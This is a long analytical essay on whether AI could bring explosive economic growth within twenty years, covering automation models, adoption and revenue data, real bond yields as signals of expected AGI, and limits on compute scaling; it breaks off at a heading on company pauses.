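The gains from automation can come late, so a forecast based on the first decade can badly underestimate the second. If machines take over 5% of the original tasks each year, with unlimited productivity in those tasks, and if σ is 0.5 and workers do not move between tasks, output grows by 5% in the first year and 11% in the eleventh. In the nineteenth year it grows by 100%, because the unautomated share of tasks falls from 10% to 5%.

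### A simulated path of growth

Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation contributed to past growth, then used their model to project future growth. To find out which tasks firms had automated since the mid-twentieth century, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list the tasks in each sector and judge when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, and that at least 87% of American businesses' productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened without new automation.

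That result depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation was only half as fast as those answers indicate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarises a talk the two gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at about half.

They simulated two futures:

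- **AI continues the historical pattern.** Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration.
- **All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.** Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth in either future eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work. In the slow future, this limit makes no visible difference for 75 years.

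The fast path starts from growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the historical US rate. If it started in 2026 instead, growth would be nearly 10% in 2046, too late for the period to include three years of such growth. But *Past Automation and Future A.I.* is a draft, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cites 13% by 2040 for what appears to be the same path in a later version. The blogger predicts at least 30% by then because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones does.

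Both simulated paths extrapolate from decades in which engineers automated one task at a time. Neither includes the sudden arrival of AGI, and an AI that mastered all cognitive work in 2032 would break the historical pattern. The simulations are good evidence that rapid automation at historical speeds takes decades to transform growth, but weaker evidence about a machine that learns new tasks by itself.

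Weak links also offer no protection against catastrophe. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may bring the dangers of AI forward while delaying the benefits, because breaking one link is enough to break a chain. An AI that excelled only at software could let someone attack the financial system long before AI could build a house.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024. He uses Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in productivity equals the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving. He expected AI to affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years and to save about 14% on each, as he explains in Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024). That gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66%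 over the decade, or 0.06% a year.

Acemoglu got the 4.6% by multiplying two estimates. AI could in principle help with nearly a fifth of work, measured by wages, but he thought firms would find it profitable in only about a quarter of that. He based the savings on trials in 2022 and 2023, in which AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. *AI Economics* (2026), a post on a personal blog, repeats the calculation with Anthropic's data on how people used Claude in late 2025. The share of work is about the same, but people seem to finish the tasks 9 to 12 times as fast. That raises the estimate to 1.8 percentage points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjustments.

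The new inputs have their own bias, since people choose to use Claude where it helps most, and conversations measure time saved less reliably than a trial does. Even so, Acemoglu's figure for savings looks far too low for current AI. Correcting it still does not imply explosive growth. If AI did that entire fifth of work at no cost, output would rise by about a quarter, or 2% a year over a decade.

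His estimate also leaves out most of what AGI would change, including new scientific discoveries and the automation of work that AI could not do in 2024. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, find the same difference across the literature, with low forecasts based on models such as GPT-4 and high ones based on AGI. Many disagreements about growth are therefore disagreements about when AGI will arrive.

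*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's institute, combines both assumptions in one model of the American economy, with σ at 0.5. In its modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, slightly more than Acemoglu's estimate implies. In the substantial scenario, it is 8.3% higher. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32% higher, and growth reaches 15% a year. The paper does not assign probabilities to these scenarios.

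The extreme scenario leaves out advances in robotics, so its growth could not last long. If cognitive work is a third of GDP, automating all of it would raise output by half, assuming the displaced workers did not move into physical jobs. The economy would reach that limit after about one more year at the scenario's pace. If the displaced workers all found physical jobs, output could at most double, and rapid growth could continue for three or four years. Whether cognitive AI alone would meet the growth marker may therefore depend on how quickly office workers can retrain and whether other large economies automate at the same time.

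### The case for explosive growth

Weak links disappear if machines can do every task, including physical ones. A business can use its profits to buy more machines, but a country can't use its output to produce more adult workers within a few years. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI would remove this limit, because the economy could grow by investing in building more workers.

They give three main reasons to expect very fast growth. The least robust, in their view, is that output would surge once if machines took over most tasks within a few years. Another is that a larger economy produces more ideas. Twice as many workers and machines make about twice as many goods with existing methods, and some of the workers invent better methods, so output more than doubles. Ideas get harder to find, but by their calculation growth would still accelerate as long as doubling all physical inputs raised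 output by a factor of at least 1.6.

The third reason is that digital workers could multiply quickly even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu assume a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which makes the computing for one digital worker cost about $15,000. An economy that invested a fifth of its output in such workers and in ordinary equipment would grow by about 30% a year. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost rises to $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow as fast. They expect chip prices to halve every two and a half years, which would bring the cost back to $15,000 in about eight years.

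They define explosive growth as more than 30% a year and think it about as likely as not this century if AGI arrives. They also warn that their models describe conditions no economist has observed. Their threshold is higher than a twenty-year forecast needs, because growth of 10% a year would already count as disruption.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. If some human tasks are always too complex for machines, growth continues at about 2% a year and wages keep rising. If task complexity has a limit and machines reach it in twenty years, growth climbs to 18% a year, but wages collapse before automation is complete. If machines reach it in only five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, AI automates many jobs quickly but a long tail of jobs remains, so wages fall and then start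 to recover in about the ninth year.

The 18% growth rate depends on how much a fully automated economy produces per dollar of capital. Korinek and Suh assume 50 cents a year. They subtract 10 cents for wear and 4 for people's preference for spending sooner, then halve the remaining 36 because people who expect to be richer save less. If a dollar of capital produced only 30 cents, growth would be 8%, just below the marker.

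*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour would still be necessary, even with unlimited computing power, if machines could never do one essential physical task. This is correct, but it assumes that such a task exists, which sceptics need to establish. They have some historical support. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI told Patel that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated, because people still work somewhere in the supply chain of every machine.

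### Robots and factories

Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000 covers only computing. They mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. If every digital worker also needed one, their formula would give growth of about 7% a year instead of 30%, and replacing worn-out robots could use up all of that growth. If robots cost $20,000, the formula gives 17%. Prices usually fall as factories make more of a product, so the cost of robots is more likely to delay fast growth than to prevent it.

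Factories worldwide now install roughly half a million industrial robots a year. If production started at that rate and doubled every year, it would take 11 years to make a billion robots, more than one for every four human workers. If production doubled every two years, it would take 19 years. If robots good enough for most physical work went into production at today's rate in 2030, the billionth would be made in 2041 or 2049. Making enough robots could therefore take just over half of a twenty-year period or nearly all of it, even after engineers have solved the technical problem.

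China's economy grew by roughly 10% a year for decades, and by 15% in the best years, which suggests that countries can build factories fast enough to support such growth. But China could copy technology and buy equipment from richer countries. For the whole world to grow that fast, AI would have to supply the designs and much of the construction labour instead.

### Clinical trials

Testing a new medicine in people often takes most of a decade, and running a thousand trials at once would not make any of them shorter. The time needed varies with the disease. Researchers tested the first COVID-19 vaccines in under a year because infections were common and quick to appear, but it takes years to find out whether a drug prevents dementia.

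Clinical trials barely limit economic growth, since medicines are a small part of GDP, but they limit gains in life expectancy much more. If AGI arrived in 2030, one full round of slow trials could finish before the twenty years end in 2046, and perhaps part of a second round that built on the first. If it arrived in 2040, most of its treatments for chronic disease would still be in trials in 2046.

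### Energy and land

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that human energy use is about a thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, and that towns and other built-up areas cover 1.5% of habitable land. The table extends those figures over twenty years, on the pessimistic assumption that energy and land use grow as fast as output.

| Growth a year | Output after twenty years | Energy use, as a share of sunlight | Built-up share of habitable land |
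|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.8 times | 0.2% | 3% |
| 10% | 6.7 times | 0.6% | 10% |
| 20% | 38 times | 3.5% | 57% |
| 30% | 190 times | 17% | More than all of it |

Neither land nor energy would stop the world economy from growing by 10% a year until 2046. At 30% a year, it would run out of land after about sixteen years, unless people built upwards or produced more on each hectare. Land and energy therefore limit explosive growth, but too late to support the sceptical forecast. Pollution and damage to nature could make these limits take effect sooner. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that greater efficiency would help much, because people tend to consume more when production becomes cheaper.

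In the short run the constraint is how fast people can build power stations and connect them to the grid, which could delay growth by years. Land in some places, such as central London, is also scarcer than land as a whole. Machines cannot make more of it, and Korinek and Suh show that a fixed resource of this kind can eventually stop growth.

### Services people want from other people

People pay to watch a human ballerina and may prefer a human judge, priest or barista even if a machine could do the job better. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, calls such work the "relational sector". Building robots and factories and running trials mainly takes time, but a preference for human workers could limit GDP permanently.

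The size of the limit depends on how much of the economy people would insist on keeping human. Erdil and Besiroglu think 5–10% is realistic, which would still let output grow more than a thousandfold if the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 0.7. In their pessimistic case, the share is 25% and σ is one-third. Output could then rise only eightfold, or 11% a year over twenty years, even if workers from every other job moved into human services. If those workers stayed where they were, output could only double, growing 3.5% a year over the same period, which many people would experience as ordinary prosperity.

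Patel doubts that human services could remain a large share of the economy. The people providing them would spend part of their income on goods made by machines, but machines would not buy human services such as a barista's. Erdil and Besiroglu add that slow GDP growth could coexist with explosive growth in energy use, chip production and military strength. For example, a country might report growth of 3% while its machines built an army that no rival could resist.

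## What adoption, jobs and interest rates show so far

AI has spread quickly and earns its makers a lot of money, but surveys and national accounts so far show little effect on output or employment. Some economists also look at the yields on long-term government bonds, because buyers have to guess how rich they will be in ten or thirty years.

### First use and regular use

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms whether they used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* weighted the answers from November 2025 by number of employees and got 11%, one percentage point lower than before. Around the same time, researchers asked executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries whether their firm used any AI technology. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese summary of the survey,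 78% of the American executives said yes.

Both figures could be right, because a bakery whose owner drafts advertisements with ChatGPT uses AI, but not to make bread. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports newer Census figures, which rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. That rise is more informative than the earlier one from 11% to 18%, because the survey question stayed the same. The earlier rise was probably due more to changes in wording and weighting than to rapid adoption by firms. If the later pace of half a percentage point a month continued, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031.

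Surveys that distinguish trying AI from relying on it show a wide gap between the two. ANI's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers 2,473 firms whose owners had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are probably keener on AI than most. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* also covers small firms, and MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* covers their workers.

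| Who answered | Any use | Deeper use |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the Goldman Sachs programme, August 2026 (ANI) | 86% | 15% have fully built AI into their core operations |
| Small American firms (PYMNTS) | 88% | 44% use it frequently |
| Workers at small American firms (MHL News) | 50% | About 3% automate whole workflows with little human involvement |
| Executives in four countries, winter 2025–26 (@IT) | 69% of firms | Executives themselves use it for 1.5 hours a week |

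Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and his colleagues compared AI with earlier technologies, using survey questions much like those the government once used to measure computer use. Nearly two years after ChatGPT came out, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and personal computers about 20% three years after the first IBM PC. At work, AI spread about as fast as the PC did. Even that comparison is slightly generous to AI, because a PC cost an office thousands of dollars, while most people already owned a device that could run ChatGPT.

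Regular use has grown much more slowly. Mint cites the same researchers' finding that 12.1% of working-age adults used generative AI every day at work in August 2024, and 12.6% a year later. Those figures predate the agents of 2026, so they are poor evidence about use today. But they show that a technology can have hundreds of millions of users (ChatGPT had 800 million a week by October 2025) while most of them use it only occasionally.

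### Revenue

Spending is a better measure of intensive use, because people seldom keep paying for something they have stopped using. AI services were earning about $50 billion a year in late 2025, according to Mint. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at an annual rate of $100 billion, the figure that Todd compared with forecasts. Such a rate is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it exceeds what a growing company has actually collected over the past year. Axios reported in late September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's rate alone was near $70 billion.

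The number of daily users barely increased in the year to August 2025, so much of this growth probably came from customers who use AI far more heavily than before, especially programmers running agents. Revenue can therefore rise very fast even if most workplaces don't change.

JPMorgan Chase estimated that AI companies would need about $650 billion a year in revenue to justify the $5 trillion that technology firms plan to spend on infrastructure by 2030. Revenue would have to double 2.7 times to reach that level from $100 billion, which would happen in 2029 if it doubled every year. But $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, and about 0.5% of Erdil's estimate of what the world pays for remote work.

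### Output and jobs

*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year before. But across all companies surveyed, the share reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it had little reason to understate the effect. However, AI can produce gains that don't show up in profits. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs and competition forces them all to cut prices, customers benefit while profits stay the same.

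In the four-country survey, about 89% of executives said AI had not affected productivity over the previous three years. On average, AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29%. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, about twice what Acemoglu forecast for a decade but far less than growth of 10% a year.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top figure, 2.8 times as much coding produced 1.3 times as many releases, as one would expect if coding were a little over a third of the work and the rest took as long as before. Downloads did not rise to match the releases, which suggests that demand also limits the gain, since people who already have enough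 apps may not want more.

The clearest sign that AI is affecting employment is among young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The first version, published a year earlier, put the gap at 13%.

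Critics reply that the decline began in 2022, before AI could do much of this work. Interest rates were rising then, and technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. The Stanford researchers compare younger and older workers, and more and less exposed jobs, within the same firm. This controls for any shock that affects a whole firm equally, but not for one that falls mainly on junior programmers, such as a hiring freeze. Still, a freeze in 2022 doesn't easily explain why the gap was wider in 2026 than in 2025.

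The small-business surveys suggest how such a gap could open without mass layoffs. Only 6% of AI users in the Goldman Sachs programme had cut staff because of AI, while 5% had added staff and 84% reported no change. But PYMNTS found that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off. Skipping hires hurts people looking for a first job without affecting those who already have one.

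The effect on total employment is small so far. If 22- to 25-year-olds are 8% of American workers and a fifth of them are in the jobs most exposed to AI, a 19% shortfall in that group is about 0.3% of all jobs. Some of those young people will have found other work. Executives in the four countries expect AI to cut employment by 0.7% by 2028, or roughly 1.75 million jobs, while a sample of American employees expects it to add 0.5%. These effects on total employment are far smaller than the marker of disruption used here, a fall of a quarter in the share of adults at work.

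Todd finds no large effect on GDP either, which is unsurprising given how little AI is used so far. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If it cut the time for each by 30%, output would be about 1.7% higher, or roughly 0.6% a year over three years. American productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons. National accounts can therefore rule out a large effect, but they could miss a smaller one that is still useful. They can also overstate AI's benefits, because building data centres adds to GDP even if nobody benefits from the computing done there.

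Both camps expected this pattern, so it favours neither. It does count against a third view, that AI is mostly hype and customers will soon stop paying for it.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Surveys measure what has already happened, but the price of a bond that matures in 2056 depends on what investors expect to happen by then. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used bond prices to test AI timelines, first in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and then in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

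Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to her then than it does now. Someone who expects to be dead has even less reason. If enough people feel either way, they save less and borrow more, and borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract what savings remain. Economists write the result as

*r* = ρ + γ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. Impatience, ρ (rho), is the return people would demand even if their circumstances never changed. They expect consumption per person to grow at rate *g*, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. If γ is 1, a person who consumes 10% more values an extra dollar about 10% less.

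With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the real rate is 3% if expected growth is 2%, and 11% if expected growth is 10%. With γ at 2, the same rise in expected growth would take the real rate from 5% to 21%. A yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ. A 50% chance of extinction within twenty years, spread evenly, is about 3.4% a year, so it would raise a 3% rate to roughly 6.5%.

In early 2023 the real yield on thirty-year American government bonds was about 1.5%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating it. In an appendix to their essay, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that it was unlikely in that period, and added that if AGI were coming, share prices should also fall at companies it could replace, such as those whose main asset is a well-trained workforce.

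Real investors are uncertain about future growth, unlike those in the example above. A promise of one dollar in ten years is worth about 74 cents today if growth stays at 2%, and 50 cents if growth jumps to 10% after five years. An investor who sees a 20% chance of the jump will pay 0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 50, or about 69 cents, which is a yield of 3.7% a year. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

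| Chance that growth jumps to 10% after five years | Ten-year real yield | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Certain | 7.0% | 9.7% |

Yields move much less than one might guess because futures in which everyone is rich have little effect on bond prices. A low yield is strong evidence that investors are not sure of explosive growth, but much weaker evidence that they consider it impossible.

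### What real yields have done

The American government sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields directly measure the real rate. The ten-year yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, gives a thirty-year yield of 3.19% on 23 November and says the ten-year yield had risen by about one percentage point in a year. On 19 November, investors bought ten-year TIPS at a yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026).

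With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, yields of 2.9% to 3.2% imply expected growth of about 2% a year, the same as in the past century. But the formula is unreliable for estimating the level of expected growth. When ten-year real yields fell to around −1% in 2021, it would have implied that people expected to get 2% poorer every year. Changes in yields may be more informative than their levels.

If the past year's one-point rise came entirely from a growing belief in explosive growth, investors' estimate of the chance of a jump in five years would have gone from zero to just under 30%. But hardly anyone attributes the whole rise to AI. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real yields rose sharply after President Trump's tariffs and again after the United States went to war with Iran. In November investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate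 within weeks to fight inflation of nearly 4%. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found, though, that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September was in the real part, so inflation fears alone don't explain it.

AI can also raise bond yields through heavy borrowing, even if no one expects it to make them rich. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, describes AI companies and governments selling large amounts of debt at the same time. By September, the largest technology companies had borrowed nearly $280 billion that year to pay for AI, according to the investment firm Merrill. Borrowing on that scale pushes up rates even if the data centres prove to be a bad investment.

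An investment strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank thinks growth expectations matter too, as Yasmin (2026) reports in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*. Strategists at the bank ING attribute a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to hopes of higher productivity, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. If the same shares applied to a one-point rise in real yields, productivity hopes would account for 0.14 points of it. By the method used for the table, that is equivalent to an extra 4% chance of explosive growth.

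### Yields fall when new models come out

A more direct test is to watch bond yields when AI news arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines yields around 30 release dates of major models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth or greater danger. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for AGI earlier.

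In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied why the natural real interest rate, the one that would prevail in normal times, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in four estimates of this rate over the three days around each AI release and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. The investment company PIMCO interprets the same kind of evidence as a sign that investors think AI will lower the natural rate.

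Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, on the simplest model, the average release cut expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Thirty releases would have cut it by about 1.5 points in three years, which is hard to believe when investors were bidding up AI shares at the same time. The other explanation under that model is that each release made investors think an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, was slightly less likely, which would be an odd response to news that AGI was closer.

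Interest rate moves around a single event are weak evidence. The ten-year real yield fell from 2.90% to 2.78% in the days around the announcement of the Riemann proof on 20 November, but was back at 2.91% by 2 December.

### Why low yields might mislead

The most serious objection to the argument is that AI's gains may go to a few people, which would explain both the low yields and the falls. The formula depends on the growth that bond buyers expect in their own consumption. Suppose average consumption grows by 5% a year because the owners of AI companies get vastly richer, while typical savers expect theirs to shrink by 1%. Those savers will put more money aside, and with ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the real rate is 1% − 1%, or zero. The owners may also save most of their gains, because they already have more than they can spend. Good news about AI would then lower yields, and paid work could collapse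 while interest rates were low.

Real yields near 3% are evidence against rapid, widely shared growth within twenty years, but they are hardly evidence against mass unemployment, which would push yields down.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers different things. A medicine that adds ten healthy years, for example, would make people much better off without making an extra dollar in 2045 less useful to them. They might even save more to pay for the additional years. The historical evidence is also mixed. Chow and colleagues found that countries with faster expected growth have higher real rates over the medium term, while earlier studies, many using shorter-term rates, found a modest link or a negative one.

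Few investors may hold the view. Pension funds and insurers own many of the long bonds, which they buy to match payments they have promised, whatever they think of AI. An investor who does hold the view can bet against those bonds, but has to pay interest on the position for years and may run out of money before being proved right. So the price mostly reflects what large institutions expect. Those institutions may also lack the relevant facts, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's report before publication.

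Investors have missed large changes before. London bond prices barely moved until the last week of July 1914, days before Britain entered the First World War. American shares reached a record on 19 February 2020, four weeks after China had sealed off Wuhan. In late 2022, Nvidia shares sold for less than a tenth of their price three years later. Investors can also be too optimistic. The real yield on ten-year US inflation-protected bonds reached 4.41% in January 2000, at the height of the internet boom, but growth in the following decade was poor. Those bonds were then new and thinly traded, which probably accounts for some of that yield. These cases are a reason to give bond prices less weight, but they aren't evidence for either early or late AGI.

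Kirchner suggests in *What's not to like about rising bond yields?* that Halperin would consider the recent rise too small to reflect a coming transformation of growth. On the table's figures, the rise is too small if investors are confident of such a transformation, but today's yields are consistent with investors putting the chance at 10%.

### Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who predict an AI catastrophe why they do not bet on it. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on *put options*, which give the right to sell shares at a fixed price and pay off if the market crashes. The rest of their savings can stay invested as usual. He suspects that those who do not buy puts do not quite believe their own forecasts.

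The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, replied that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously and sees a smaller chance that it kills everyone. Betting against shares would lose money if AI boosted the economy and would be pointless if it killed everyone. Strange Loop Canon, another blog, accepts that no bet is available to people who expect doom without warning, though it calls their belief unfalsifiable.

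Cowen answers that most bad scenarios would include frightening events well before the end, when the puts could be sold at a profit. In *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he also says it is strange to foresee the danger but assume that nobody else will notice as the evidence grows. If the end did come suddenly, a buyer would lose only some savings that she would not have lived to spend.

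This is a good reply to someone who expects a series of worsening disasters, but it does not answer Chivers's position. A put is worth buying only if one thinks a crash *that investors survive* is more likely than the put's price implies, and a person can fear extinction without thinking that. Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, points out that people worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to buy shares such as Nvidia's, and that this advice paid off well. They did put money on their views, but only on their belief that AI would become powerful.

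Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, estimated what shares should be worth if one takes doom seriously, and got about 20 times yearly profit, close to their actual price. In a simple valuation, if investors require a return of 8% a year and expect profits to grow by 3%, a share is worth 1/(0.08 − 0.03), or 20 times profit. If they also see a 2% yearly risk of extinction but expect 5% growth, the price is 1/(0.08 + 0.02 − 0.05), still 20 times profit. The higher growth offsets the extinction risk, so one can't tell from share prices whether investors expect both or neither.

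In the formula for interest rates, risk and growth add up instead. The same 2% risk and two extra points of growth would raise the real rate from its present 3% to 7%. Shapira titled that part of his discussion "Where Cowen Has Me".

Someone who expects AI to either make people rich or kill them would therefore do better to bet against long-term bonds than to buy put options. Anyone who bet against those bonds in early 2023 has made money, because the thirty-year real yield has doubled since then. But if ING is right about the recent rise, AI accounts for only a small part of the increase.

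## Whether shortages, accidents or governments could delay AI for decades

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, so it cannot keep multiplying for long. This is one reason many forecasters put so much of their probability of AGI on the next few years. If AGI does not arrive before growth in computing power slows, it may take much longer.

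### How long computing power can keep multiplying

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. The table shows how long fivefold growth could last if world output is $115 trillion in 2026 and grows by 3% a year, and if each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, roughly the historical rate. Spending would then have to multiply by 5/1.3, or about 3.8, each year. One calculation starts from the $50 billion that OpenAI's president said the company would spend on computing in 2026, and the other starts from $1 trillion for the whole industry.

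| Yearly growth in computing power | OpenAI's spending reaches 1% of world output | OpenAI's spending reaches 10% | The industry's spending reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 1.9 years |
| Fourfold | 2.9 years | 5.0 years | 2.2 years |
| Threefold | 3.9 years | 6.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Twofold | 7.8 years | 13.6 years | 6.1 years |

Ten percent of world output would be an extraordinary sum, since governments spend about 2.5% on their armed forces. At fivefold annual growth, the industry would reach 10% in about 2028 and OpenAI alone in about 2030. A single company can grow quickly for longer than the industry because it can take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of AI computing and quadrupled it each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After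 that, they could grow only about as fast as the total.

Cheaper chips would hardly change the result. If each dollar bought 50% more computing power every year instead of 30%, the industry would reach 10% about three months later. Faster economic growth would change it much more. If AI made the world economy double every year, as in Erdil's feedback loop, spending could double every year without taking a larger share of it.

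Shortages may slow the growth before the money runs out. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022 partly because chip factories could switch from other products to AI. Once most of those factories' output goes to AI, further growth requires new factories. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, complained of a shortage of memory chips in a January interview with Albergotti (2026), *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, and expected something else to run short next.

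Electricity may be harder to find than chips. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes a 2025 Epoch AI projection in which the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 has 2 million chips, costs $200 billion and needs 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. The data centres OpenAI used at the end of 2025 had a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. Companies could get around a power shortage at one site by splitting a training run between several.

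Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates one to two years for a data centre, two to three for a very large power plant and four to five for a new leading-edge chip factory. It also estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to 2035. Epoch assumed that the dollar value of OpenAI's computing power was growing 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI later planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026, so the slowdown had not begun by then.

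Training runs cannot keep getting longer either. Their length has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, in about 2027.

Toby Ord expects a slowdown for a different reason. In *How well does RL scale?*, Ord (2025) found that most of the gains from reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that produced reasoning models, come from letting a model think for longer about each problem. This costs money every time someone uses the model. In a later online discussion, he said he expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027. METR, by contrast, tentatively expected no bottleneck to stop Anthropic's progress before late 2027.

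### What a slowdown would do to the odds

Scott Alexander expects a shortage of computing power in about 2028. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If he means the end of each year, the chance is about 17% a year until the end of 2027 and about 6% a year after that. If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2028, the expected wait is therefore longer than before, but his figures still imply only a one-in-three chance that it will not arrive by the end of 2045.

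Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast shows how computing power affects the odds. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, she estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI and how quickly companies were gaining access to it. She counted *effective* computing power, which accounts for better algorithms as well as chips.

Nobody knows how much computation AGI needs. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective computing power has a 10% chance of being enough. The chance of reaching AGI in any year then depends on the factor by which companies increase that power during the year.

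| Chips | Algorithms | Chance of AGI each year | Chance from 2031 to 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | Threefold a year | 12% | 86% |
| 1.5-fold | Threefold | 7% | 67% |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 4% | 45% |

The 10% is an invented number, and with 5% the last two rows would end at 41% and 25%. Fivefold growth in chips cannot last until 2046, so the first row is only for comparison. A slowdown in chips alone would lower the odds moderately, but the odds would fall much more if algorithms also slowed, as Erdil's argument about algorithms that need ever more computing power implies they would. Epoch AI expects no "wall", because a company that stopped increasing its spending would still add chips for years and could train new models on those it had.

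Cotra's result is a reason to be wary of relying on such calculations. She put AGI in the 2050s. Alexander thinks that was about twenty years too late, even though most of her assumptions have held up, including the central one that more computing power would drive progress.

### Pauses by the companies

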